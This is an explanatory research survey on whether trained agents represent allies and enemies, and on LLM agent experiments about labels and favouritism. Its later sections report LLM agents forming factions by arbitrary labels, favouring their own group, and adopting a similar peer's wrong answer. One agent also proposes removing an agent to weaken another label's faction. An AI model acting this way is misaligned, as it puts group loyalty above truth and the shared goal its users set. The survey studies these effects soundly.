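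Each agent received an 84-by-84-pixel image from its own viewpoint fifteen times a second. It got no list of players and no map of the layout, which changed from game to game. The screen showed which team the agent was on and the state of the flags. On indoor maps, the walls of each base were its team's color, red or blue.

The agents came from a population of 30. For each game, the program picked one agent at random, added three others of similar skill and split the four at random into red and blue teams. A teammate in one game could be an opponent in the next, so agents could not use style of play to tell which side a player was on, just as in self-play.

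The agents played for both colours, so a rule such as "tag blue players" would have failed in half of their games. An agent that relied on colour had to compare its own colour with the other player's.

### Reading 200 facts from an agent's memory

The probes in this study were logistic regressions. Such a probe takes the list h of values in the agent's memory at one moment, multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

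P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

The researchers know the true answer from the game engine. They choose the weights w and the constant b to fit some games, then test the probe on others. They do not change the agent's network.

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and asked each one at five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. This gave 200 facts, including whether the agent was carrying the flag, whether its teammate had recently been in view and whether it was about to enter the opponents' base. They fitted the probes on 4.5 million game situations and ran the same probes on an untrained network for comparison.

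Each probe's score is how often it ranks a random "yes" moment above a random "no" moment, so guessing scores 50%. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91%, compared with 70% for an agent trained by self-play. The paper's text gives no separate scores for facts about teammates and opponents, but it describes the order in which knowledge appeared. The agent's memory first held information about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and the teammate's situation.

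This order makes sense because an agent can score with the flag before it has learned to use a partner. The rewards changed in a similar way. Each agent had its own reward values for 13 game events, and an evolutionary process adjusted them to win more games. The reward for picking up the flag was large early on but later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent doubled.

A good score on a question about teammates would be more informative than a good score on colour. Let o be 1 if the agent is red and −1 if it is blue, and define p the same way for the player in view. If the network stored only these two numbers, a linear probe with weights a and b and constant c would give the following scores.

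| Agent | Player in view | Relation | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Teammate | a + b + c |
| Blue | Blue | Teammate | −a − b + c |
| Red | Blue | Opponent | a − b + c |
| Blue | Red | Opponent | −a + b + c |

The two teammate scores have the same average as the two opponent scores, so no choice of weights can separate teammates from opponents. If a linear probe separates them in data balanced across the four cases, the network must already have computed whether two agents are teammates. Random connections also combine their inputs to some extent, so a comparison with an untrained network is needed to tell how much of the separation comes from training.

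A probe for whether an agent has recently seen its teammate could also do fairly well by reading the agent's location. Teammates start at the same base, so an agent that has just left its base has probably seen its partner. A stricter version would use only moments at similar places on the map with one other player in view, and would test whether the probe can identify which side that player was on.

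### A neuron for a teammate with the flag

Jaderberg and colleagues also found one neuron that became active whenever the agent's teammate had the flag and stayed inactive the rest of the time. This information was spread over many neurons after 45,000 training games, but by about 200,000 games it could be read from one neuron.

To find such neurons, the researchers recorded 100 games against scripted bots and looked for the neuron whose activity best predicted the answer to a yes-or-no question using a single cut-off, such as "yes if the activity is above 0.3". A neuron qualified if this rule was right at more than 97% of the 450,000 time steps. That threshold would mean little for a rare event, because always answering "no" would pass if the teammate held the flag for less than nine seconds of a five-minute game. This is unlikely to explain the result, since these agents carried flags often.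 On average, a pair of them captured 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans.

The neuron is still weak evidence that the agent recognises a teammate on sight. Under the rules, only the agent or its teammate can carry the opponents' flag. If the flag is neither at its base nor on the ground, and the agent doesn't have it, the teammate must have it. The network could infer this from the flag display on the screen without identifying any player. It also received its latest reward as an input, and "teammate picked up the flag" was one of the 13 events with their own reward values.

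Another neuron, which was active when an opponent held the agent's flag, gives better evidence that players' appearance matters. The researchers measured which pixels most influenced it in one scene. At first these pixels showed the opponent with the flag, and two steps later they showed both opponents. Once the agent's team had tagged the carrier and recovered the flag, the most influential pixels were in the on-screen display. The researchers did not test whether changing the opponents' colours would stop the neuron from responding.

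### Human teammates

Forty people with experience of first-person games played in a tournament with the trained agents. After two practice games against bots, each played seven games in randomly mixed teams of humans and agents. Nobody told them which players were agents, and they could not talk to each other. Humans beat a pair of agents only when partnered with an agent, and then only 5% of the time. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players (Jaderberg et al., 2019).

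Human players rated the agents as collaborative, which is evidence against the idea that the agents recognised teammates by a private behavioural convention. The human players had never trained with the agents and could not have known such a convention. If the agents had helped only players who behaved like their own population, they would have treated their human partners as opponents, and people probably would not have rated them as collaborative. A colour label works for any partner. The training conditions also support this explanation, because colour always identified a player's team and habits gave no information about it.

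However, the tournament doesn't prove that the agents used colour. A player carrying the blue flag towards the red base is on the red team, whether the player is a human or an agent. An agent could have identified its partner from actions like this even if they shared no habits, because the actions follow from the rules. The colours were also correct in every game, so they never conflicted with the players' behaviour.

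Mistakes about a partner would also have done little harm. The rules provide for tagging opponents only, so an agent that fired at its human teammate would have wasted time without removing the teammate from play. A fair number of these mistakes can go unnoticed in win rates, so the researchers would have had to count how often agents aimed at their partners to detect them.

### Why a readable fact may have no effect

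A probe can recover a value that doesn't affect the network's output, as in the toy network that computed a sum and never used it. A team-trained agent may also store the same fact more than once. Suppose two internal values, h₁ and h₂, are both 1 when the player in view is a teammate and −1 when it is an opponent, and the agent fires whenever h₂ is negative. A probe can read the player's side perfectly from h₁, but changing h₁ from 1 to −1 has no effect on the agent. Making the same change to h₂ causes the agent to fire at its teammate.

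Probes can also find the wrong fact. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues used a method that needs no labelled examples to look inside a game-playing network for its estimate of how well the game was going. In some layers, the probe instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. A probe for "teammate" could similarly find "near my base" or "not carrying a flag".

A network may store information about a partner only when that information is useful. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) tested this in five layouts of the cooking game Overcooked. It used linear probes to look for a partner's speed and competence in the memory of agents playing with unfamiliar partners. One comparison group had trained with the same range of partners but without being able to influence them. The paper concluded that agents model their partners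 only when it matters. Speed and competence are different from team membership, but the same reasoning suggests that a network with a reliable colour label would gain little from storing other evidence about sides.

### Overwriting named concepts

An intervention tests whether an agent uses a fact by changing the network's record of that fact and observing how the agent's behavior changes. In an ordinary network, the experimenter must first find the record. Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues avoided this step in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* by designing a network with named records. Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, describes the experiments in full.

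The design is called a concept bottleneck policy. Its first part, f, turns an observation o into estimates of named facts, such as where the teammate is or whether it is holding a dish. The second part chooses an action a from those estimates and receives nothing else:

π(a | o) = π_act(a | f(o)).

Training combines two aims in one quantity to minimise,

L = L_RL + λL_C,

where L_RL is the usual term for earning reward, L_C is the error in the estimates compared with the true values from the simulator, and λ sets how much accuracy counts. With λ at 0.5 or below, the agents earned about as much as ordinary ones. With λ above 0.75, their performance fell.

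To test how much a trained policy relies on a fact, the experimenter runs the policy once as normal and once with the estimate of that fact overwritten, for example with zero. The drop in return, the total reward in a game, measures how much the policy depended on the estimate.

Grupen trained ten policies for pairs of agents in a cooking game, where they put three tomatoes in a pot, wait, and serve the soup. Each test ran 100 games for each of five random seeds. He also trained agents to play two-against-two capture the flag on a grid, where each agent sees only a five-by-five window.

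| Setting | Overwritten estimates that lowered the return |
|---|---|
| Kitchen with two sets of equipment, agents divide the work | Those about the teammate (a large drop) |
| Same kitchen, each agent cooks alone | None of those about the teammate |
| Kitchen with a barrier, so agents must pass items across | Those about the teammate (to near zero for every policy) |
| Capture the flag, red defender | Its own orientation, one blue player's orientation, the red flag's position |
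| Capture the flag, red attacker | Every player's orientation, both flags' positions |

Both kinds of policy could deliver soup in the first kitchen, but they responded differently to the intervention. When Grupen overwrote the estimates about the teammate one at a time, only the one for orientation mattered. This was unexpected, so he checked whether the effect came from using a value unlike any in training. Values that the agent had often produced itself had the same effect. New policies trained without orientation among the concepts relied instead on whether the teammate had soup.

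In the cooking game, the only other agent is the teammate, so these results can't show whether the network distinguishes a teammate from any other agent. Capture the flag has both teammates and opponents. In that game, the defender relied on its estimate of an opponent but not on its estimate of its own teammate, while the attacker relied on its estimates of everyone. Which estimates an agent relied on seems to have depended on which players it dealt with in its role, rather than on which side they were on.

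The named concepts in that game cover positions, orientations, who is carrying a flag, the paint on the floor and a tile that shows whether the flags are at home, but none of them identifies players as allies or enemies. If the estimates about each player always occupied the same place in the list, that place would have indicated the player's team, and overwriting an orientation would not have changed it.

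A fall in return also doesn't show what went wrong. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, agent 1 had learned to watch agent 4, which left its apples behind when it went to clean the river. Overwriting agent 1's estimates left it without a correct estimate of agent 4's orientation, and it collided with agent 2. The overwriting therefore affected agents 1 and 2 together, as if they had been coordinating. In a combat game, the experimenter would therefore also have to record whom the agent targets.

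The names may not capture everything that passes through the bottleneck either. The exact value of an "orientation" estimate could carry other information. To test for this, Grupen replaced all the estimates in Clean Up with the true values. The return fell slightly, so the agents were probably sending a little extra information through their estimates.

An intervention can also repair an agent's behaviour. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), experimenters replaced wrong estimates with correct ones, which partly made up for differences between simulation and the real world.

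### Research in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on the inner workings of multi-agent policies doesn't address how they represent team membership. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) sorts the available methods into three groups. Some identify which parts of an observation influenced a decision, but usually only one step at a time. Others trace behaviour back to influential moments in training, but generally don't explain why an agent chose a particular action. The rest summarise a whole policy, but they require so much computation that they have been limited to small tasks with a single agent.

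Several studies examine how agents work together in a team that is already defined. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) estimates how much each combination of agents contributes to a team's success. In a StarCraft battle of five units against six, agent 3 contributed most when paired with agent 4 (3.88) or agent 5 (3.34), and these pairs were concentrating their fire on the same enemy. Zhu and Chen's *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a concept bottleneck to divide credit among teammates. Neither study examines how an agent identifies its allies, and StarCraft observations usually include that information.

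Other researchers have begun to look for agents' plans. Bush and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to read where an agent playing the puzzle game Sokoban intended to move itself and its boxes. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a first attempt to extend this to two agents by looking in one agent's memory for what the other is about to do. An agent might predict an opponent's next move as carefully as a teammate's, so a representation of another agent's intentions may not be evidence of shared interest.

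*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) translates trained policies into approximate logical rules and measures how much the rules differ. The rules of two agents that shared a warehouse task became more alike in form during training. In a game with an adversary, however, the rules of agents on the same side differed in meaning nearly as much as those of adversaries. Comparing other agents' policies with its own would therefore have given an agent in that game little help in identifying its teammates. The differences also kept changing after the agents' rewards had levelled off, so a comparison made at one point in training might not hold later.

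As of December 2026, no published study appears to have found an ally-or-enemy feature in a team-trained network, changed only that feature, and recorded whom the agent then attacked.

### Changing only the teammate feature

Such a test could start from a probe. Its weights w define a direction in the agent's memory, and the experimenter can move the memory h along that direction until the probe's score reaches a chosen value s:

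h′ = h + ((s − w·h) / (w·w)) w.

For example, let w = (3, 4), h = (1, 2) and b = 0, with positive scores meaning "teammate". The score w·h + b is 3 + 8 = 11. To change it to −11, the experimenter adds −22/25 times w to h, giving h′ = (−1.64, −1.52). The component of h along any direction at right angles to w stays the same. For instance, 4h₁ − 3h₂ is −2 both before and after. If the network stores position or health in such a direction, the edit doesn't change that information.

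The experimenter would make this change while one other player is in view and repeat it at every step, because otherwise the next image would restore the original value. A game with friendly fire would show the result most clearly. In capture the flag, the experimenter would have to rely on attempted tags instead.

The agent must play for both colours in the test, because otherwise a feature for "opponent" and a feature for "blue" would give the same results. The table shows the behaviour expected under each possibility when the experimenter pushes the feature towards "opponent" in an agent that normally attacks opponents and spares partners.

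| What the agent sees | The feature means "opponent" | The feature means "blue" | The policy doesn't use the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red agent sees its red partner | Attacks | Attacks | Spares |
| A blue agent sees its blue partner | Attacks | Spares | Spares |
| A blue agent sees a red opponent | Attacks | Spares | Attacks |

Pushing the memory equally far in a random direction would be a useful control. If that also makes the agent fire at its partner, the original intervention has merely disrupted the network. After the original intervention, the agent should still be able to aim and navigate. If that intervention changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, since the network may hold a second copy of the information, as in the example with h₁ and h₂.

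Alternatively, the experimenter could train a concept bottleneck policy with "this player is on my team" as one of its concepts, then overwrite that concept's value. The experimenter would not have to search for the feature, but would have to randomize the order of the player list so that it did not reveal the teams. The results also may not apply to ordinary networks, which do not have this concept built in.

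Even a clear result would not show which cue the agent uses to identify teammates. The network might set its "teammate" feature from a player's colour, the flag the player is carrying or a familiar way of moving, and then act on the feature in the same way. An experimenter could test this by swapping two players' colours and reading the probe without altering the agent's memory. If the probe's score follows the colours, then colour sets the feature. The experimenter could also read the probe when a player in a third colour comes into view, before the agent has decided whether to shoot.

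## Language-model agents with true, false and arbitrary labels

Researchers can change a language-model agent's team label just by editing its prompt, and several research groups did so in 2025 and 2026. Most of them used prompts to divide general-purpose models into teams and did not train the models in those teams, so the agents had not learned to share rewards with one side and compete against another.

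These experiments therefore show how models treat labels after general training, which includes a vast amount of human writing about teams, loyalty and prejudice. They don't show how training through thousands of matches against another team would change this. The models may also be reproducing a published result. Around 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel found that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, and the models' training data presumably includes accounts of that finding.

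### Factions that follow the label

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* comes closest to a label swap. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents to reach a joint decision. The agents ran on three, four or five families of openly available models: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and, in the largest groups, GLM. Each group succeeded or failed together, and no agent had a persona or a private goal.

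In one game, Leader Election, every agent votes for a representative each round, and the group succeeds once one candidate has at least three quarters of the votes. In the other, Exclusion, every agent votes to remove a peer, and removal requires about two thirds of the votes. The group succeeds when it has shrunk to the size its smallest family had at the start. In both games, each agent sends its vote and a short message to two peers of its choice each round. Most games have a limit of 20 rounds.

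The researchers varied only the labels. Some groups had no labels. In others, agents saw the true model family of every agent, including their own. Other groups saw shuffled family names that were false for every agent, and the rest saw colours such as teal and coral. The researchers ran each configuration 50 times.

The researchers built an agreement graph to detect factions from the votes. The graph has an arrow from agent A to agent B if A ever wrote to B. The arrow's weight is the share of A's messages after which B's next vote matched the vote A had announced. If A wrote to B in four rounds and B's next vote matched three times, the weight is 3/4. A group counted as factional only if it met both criteria: agents with the same label agreed more than agents with different labels, and the communities in the graph matched the labels. A standard algorithm found these communities from the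 number of matching votes, without using the labels.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how well the communities match the labels. Mutual information, I, is the number of bits that an agent's community reveals about its label. Random communities also reveal a little in a small group, so AMI subtracts the amount expected by chance, E. If the communities and labels divide the agents into groups of the same sizes, and H is the uncertainty about an agent's label, then

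AMI = (I − E) / (H − E).

AMI is 1 for a perfect match between communities and labels and about 0 for a random one, but a middling score can still mean a nearly perfect match. With nine agents and three labels, three agents to each, H is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits and E is 0.485 bits. If the communities match the labels except that two agents have swapped places, I is 0.973 bits and AMI is (0.973 − 0.485)/(1.585 − 0.485) = 0.44.

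| Labels the agents saw | Communities compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True names | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled names | Names shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled names | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

All 24 experiments with true or shuffled names produced factions, and none of the 12 without labels did. Colours also split every group, even though, unlike the colours in the boat race, they had never predicted anything. With nine agents in equal families, shuffled colours gave an AMI of 0.95 in Exclusion, higher than any set of family names did, so the reputation of a name like Qwen can't be the cause.

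Under shuffling, the true families passed the test for factions in only two experiments, both with nine agents in families of four (P), three (Q) and two (R). With these sizes, shuffling could not fully separate labels from families. Every agent needed a false label, so the four P labels had to go to four of the five agents in Q and R. Only one of those five could get a different label, so either all of Q or all of R was labelled P. A split along the labels therefore kept that family together too.

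Models from one family might still recognise each other's writing, so the researchers calculated how well each model predicted the other agents' messages. Each model predicted messages from its own family slightly better, whatever the labels. The researchers then calculated how likely each agent was, given its full prompt at that moment, to cast the same vote as a particular peer. This probability hardly depended on the peer's family when there were no labels, but with shuffled labels it was higher for peers with the same false name. GPT-OSS agents were an exception in one set of Exclusion games, where they were slightly less likely to adopt votes from their own family when the labels were true.

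The agents were unlikely to notice a false label. When asked, models without a label correctly named their family 35% of the time. Models given a false label repeated it 78% of the time and named their true family 11% of the time.

### What the factions cost

Groups with true labels succeeded in 81% of runs on average, compared with 96% for groups without labels, and took 30% more rounds than the unlabelled groups. These averages leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, where only 8 of 100 unlabelled groups and no labelled ones succeeded. The largest measured drop in success rate was in Exclusion with 12 agents, from 82.5% to 50%.

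Agents split by label even when they had a better basis for choosing a leader. In Leader Election, all the candidates are equally good and the group has to agree on one, so agents may have used the labels only to break the tie. Voting for their own label then wouldn't mean they treated the others as opponents. In another version of the game, the elected leader's answer to a difficult science question became the group's answer. Groups with true labels still divided by family, with AMI between 0.28 and 0.40, and with nine agents their success rate fell from 82% to 75%.

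In one of these games, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent with a wrong one, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. A round later, it adopted the wrong answer. The group elected the other agent and got the question wrong.

The strength of the effect depends on the models. When Del Giudice and colleagues removed Gemma, AMI fell from 0.76 to 0.53 in balanced nine-agent Exclusion with true labels, though the groups still split.

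### Arbitrary groups and supposed humans

In Tajfel's experiments, people divided rewards between two others. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, which they divided arbitrarily into two groups. An agent chose one of 13 columns, each of which set the points for two recipients. Column 7 gave both the same number of points. When the recipients came from different groups, lower-numbered columns gave more to the agent's own group and less to the other.

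The researchers used three sets of payoffs, which differed in how much the other group lost for each gain to the agent's own group. In another version, they told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The table shows the average column chosen.

| Typical effect of moving one column lower | Both recipients from own group | One from each group | One from each group, other group said to be human |
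|---|---|---|---|
| Own +2, other −4 | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Own +1, other −1 | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Own +4, other −2 | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

Agents favoured their own group over another group of agents, but not over a group described as human. No humans took part, so the description alone removed the preference. The preference returned when statements planted in the agents' profiles or memories suggested that the humans were simulated.

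Wang and colleagues suggest that models absorb group bias from human text and separately learn a norm of treating humans fairly, which they apply only when they believe the other party is human. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers tested only one small model and did not examine its internal workings. The finding is reassuring for a human who joins a group of agents only as long as the agents believe that the person is human.

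### When favouritism costs something

The agents in that experiment could not keep any points for themselves. Chen (2026) argues in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that this is why labels alone had such large effects in earlier work. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in societies that typically had eight agents and two randomly named groups, such as Blue and Gold.

For ten rounds, each agent divided 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of the other group. It then made a series of single decisions under different conditions. Favouritism is the number of points given to the agent's own group member minus the number given to the other group's member. In the version where agents may keep points, if an agent keeps 2, gives 6 to its own group member and gives 2 to the other group's member, its favouritism is 4.

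Chen separated the effect of the label alone from the added effect of the shared history by comparing decisions with and without the labels and the record of earlier rounds.

| Model | Label alone, costless | Label alone, costly | Added by history, costless | Added by history, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.72 | 1.53 | −0.24 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
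| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Among the models that had shown a large effect of the label alone, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 once agents could keep points. History then had a larger effect, adding about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. When agents could not keep points, they often gave nearly all of them to their own group because of the label alone, so history could add little.

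This criticism applies directly to Wang and colleagues' task, but less clearly to the factions in Leader Election and Exclusion. Those agents also had no individual stake, but dividing into factions lowered the whole group's chance of success. They interacted for many rounds, so a weak initial preference for a label could have grown as agents observed each other acting on it, as Chen's finding that history strengthens favouritism would predict.

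The size of Chen's effects depends on how the prompt is worded, especially in smaller models. Rewriting the prompt as plain prose cut the history effect for GPT-4.1 mini from 3.77 to −0.10. The effect stayed above 2 for the nine stronger OpenAI models under all four wordings.

### Norms and reputations

Chen then replaced the real history with scripted ones to find out what agents were taking from it. In one script, each group favoured itself. In another, everyone split points equally, and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, each group favoured itself, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy towards the agent and the candidate from the other group had been generous. The final choice didn't include labels, but the agent could recognise both candidates by name.

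| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits equally | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All fifteen OpenAI models favoured the other group after seeing members of their own group favour it. This is good evidence that they were not merely imitating Tajfel's experiments, in which people favoured their own side. This copying also explains GPT-6 Astra's fairness in the live games, because Astra split the points equally from the start and then saw a history of equal treatment. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

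In the fourth script, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group's member. Showing the labels in the final choice shifted some mid-sized models back towards favouring their own group. For GPT-4.1, favouritism rose from −1.6 to +0.5.

Chen concludes that agents conform to what they have seen their group do and use the label to extend that behaviour to strangers. The agents may also be partly continuing a familiar pattern, since on 13 of the 15 models a record of only the agent's own past choices was enough to produce favouritism of about 4.5 to 8 points.

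When Chen hid the labels after a real history of interaction, agents still favoured their own group. But when Chen also gave the two candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of 15 models, so the agents had been recognising individuals they knew. The psychologist Messi Lee had interpreted similar favouritism in an earlier study as a lasting group bias.

Chen also separated the effect of labels from that of acquaintance by offering agents the chance to change groups. Few accepted, so Chen added a scripted continuation for every agent in which it had moved. On 14 of 15 models, agents choosing between two strangers then favoured the one with their new label over the one with their old label. Agents on five models, including o3 and GPT-6 Astra, kept rewarding former group members who had treated them well, while agents on others, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, switched entirely to favouring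 the new group.

### Similar personas

An agent can also favour others because they resemble it, even without group labels. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a persona, such as a 35-year-old software engineer who values evidence. The agent first answered a multiple-choice question alone. Two peers then recommended different wrong answers. One peer had a persona similar to the agent's, such as a data scientist, and the other had a dissimilar one, such as an artist.

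The researchers counted only cases in which the agent's first answer was right. They measured how often it switched to each peer's wrong answer, then subtracted the dissimilar peer's rate from the similar peer's. If an agent switches to the similar peer's answer 30% of the time and the dissimilar peer's 10% of the time, the difference is 20 percentage points.

This difference grew with the gap in similarity. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it rose from 4.3 points at the smallest gap to 20.8 at the largest for GPT-4o, from 1.0 to 20.3 for DeepSeek-V3, and from 0.0 to 35.5 for Qwen3-8B. The difference was largest in subjects where the model was least accurate on its own.

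Similarity mattered less when there was no competing advice. When only one peer recommended a wrong answer, GPT-4o adopted it 38.3% of the time if the peer was similar and 30.8% if the peer was dissimilar. Correct advice from a dissimilar peer helped little. At the largest gap, GPT-4o was right 52.8% of the time when both peers were wrong, 58.0% when only the dissimilar peer was right, and 87.0% when only the similar peer was right.

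Lei and colleagues interpret this as loyalty overriding the truth, but an agent playing its assigned character could produce the same pattern. Someone who values evidence might reasonably trust a data scientist over an artist who prefers intuition. The preference also shrank towards zero when the researchers hid the peers' personas. Only the persona descriptions could reveal a resemblance, since each peer otherwise contributed just one sentence stating its answer. A simple instruction to ignore similarity reduced the preference substantially.

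### Playing against a declared copy

The closest possible resemblance is to an exact copy. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models cooperate more when they are told that they face themselves. Their game lasts 20 rounds. In each round, both players receive 10 points and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the players share it equally, so a player that contributes C points when the total is T ends the round with

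(10 − C) + 1.6T/2.

Each point a player contributes returns only 0.8 to that player, so keeping it is more profitable whatever the other player does. But if both contribute everything, each gets 16, compared with 10 if neither contributes. A player certain that the other player will make the same choice should therefore contribute everything.

In the first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The researchers told each model either that it was playing itself, which was false, or that it was playing "another AI agent". They also instructed the models to prioritise the common good or to maximise their own points, or gave them neither instruction. The table shows how the false statement changed average contributions when both players had the same instruction.

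| Model | Common good, first study | Common good, second study | Own points, first study | Own points, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first study, models with the selfish instruction contributed more when told their opponent was a copy of themselves, which is consistent with the argument about identical choices, while models with the cooperative instruction contributed less. The second study reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name each round and no longer asked for reasons. Most effects became much smaller, some changed direction, and not all of the remaining differences are statistically significant.

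The third study used four real copies of one model and told them so in half of the games. With the cooperative instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when told. With the selfish instruction, Qwen3 also contributed more when told, but Llama 4 contributed less. Long and Teplica suspect that models respond to the idea of an opponent with similar abilities, which could be a reason to trust it or to be wary of it.

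These models had only a name to identify the other agent, unlike the networks that Oesterheld and colleagues trained. Two agents with the same name may still choose differently, because the same model can be given different instructions.

### Actual resemblance or a statement about it

Neither Long and Teplica nor Lei and colleagues tested the effect of actual resemblance. Long and Teplica kept the real opponents the same within each comparison and changed only what the models were told. In Lei and colleagues' experiment, resemblance existed only in the persona descriptions.

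The unlabelled groups in Leader Election and Exclusion are a better test. All agents of one family ran on the same network, so each group contained several copies of every model, and they exchanged messages for many rounds. Yet the communities hardly matched the families, with AMI of at most 0.08. When the researchers added false labels, agents sided with models that shared only their name. In these games, being told that another agent was similar changed whom agents agreed with, while actual similarity had little or no effect. However, texts longer than these messages might reveal more.

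Models sometimes prefer their own text. Long and Teplica describe a 2024 study in which Panickssery and colleagues found that models could distinguish their own writing from that of other models and of humans. After extra training, the models that were better at this also preferred their own text more strongly. In another 2024 study, Davidson and colleagues asked models to pick out their own answer from a set and found no consistent self-recognition. The models seemed to choose the best answer instead.

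A model may prefer its own text without recognising it as its own. Wataoka and colleagues (2025), cited by Del Giudice and colleagues, argue that models prefer text that is predictable to them. This usually includes a model's own text, but also much text by others. An agent with this preference would favour any writer whose text it found predictable, without having to represent that writer as a copy of itself or a teammate.

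### Favouring one's own and harming others

Exclusion is the only one of these games in which agents vote against each other, but the agreement graph doesn't show whom they voted to remove. Two agents with the same label get a strong link whether they agree to remove an agent with a different label or one who shares theirs. Del Giudice and colleagues do not report how many removal votes went to agents with other labels.

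Excerpts in the appendix show that agents sometimes chose targets by label. One agent, labelled Gemma but running on GPT-OSS, proposed removing an agent labelled GPT to cut that faction from three members to two. Another, labelled Nemotron, looked for support among other Nemotrons for removing an agent labelled GPT. The excerpts don't show how often this happened. Removal was also a mild form of harm, since a removed agent lost no reward and the group could not win without removing most of its members.

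In Wang and colleagues' task, an agent could favour its own group only by taking points from the other, but comparing the payoffs helps to separate the wish to benefit one group from the wish to harm the other. In two of the three payoff sets, a typical step towards the agent's own group widens the gap between the recipients by six points. In the first, its own side gains 2 and the other loses 4. In the second, its own side gains 4 and the other loses 2. Agents moved 2.1 columns from their usual choice in the first set and 3.9 in the second, the opposite of what we would expect if they mainly aimed to harm the other group. The benefit to their own group apparently mattered more, although the agents may also have been avoiding choices that lowered the two recipients' combined points.

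Chen's agents could keep their points, so they did not have to choose between the two groups. After a scripted history in which two members of an agent's own group persecuted it and the rest went along with the persecution, most models stopped favouring the group. Agents on 13 of 15 models kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points instead of giving them to the other group. They gave almost nothing to the members who had persecuted them.

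Persecution by the other group had no consistent effect on favouritism, which rose by 2.4 points for GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 for GPT-5.1. Most of the hostility in these experiments was therefore towards particular individuals who had caused harm. But agents could only withhold points, not take them away, so the results don't show whether they would have attacked anyone.
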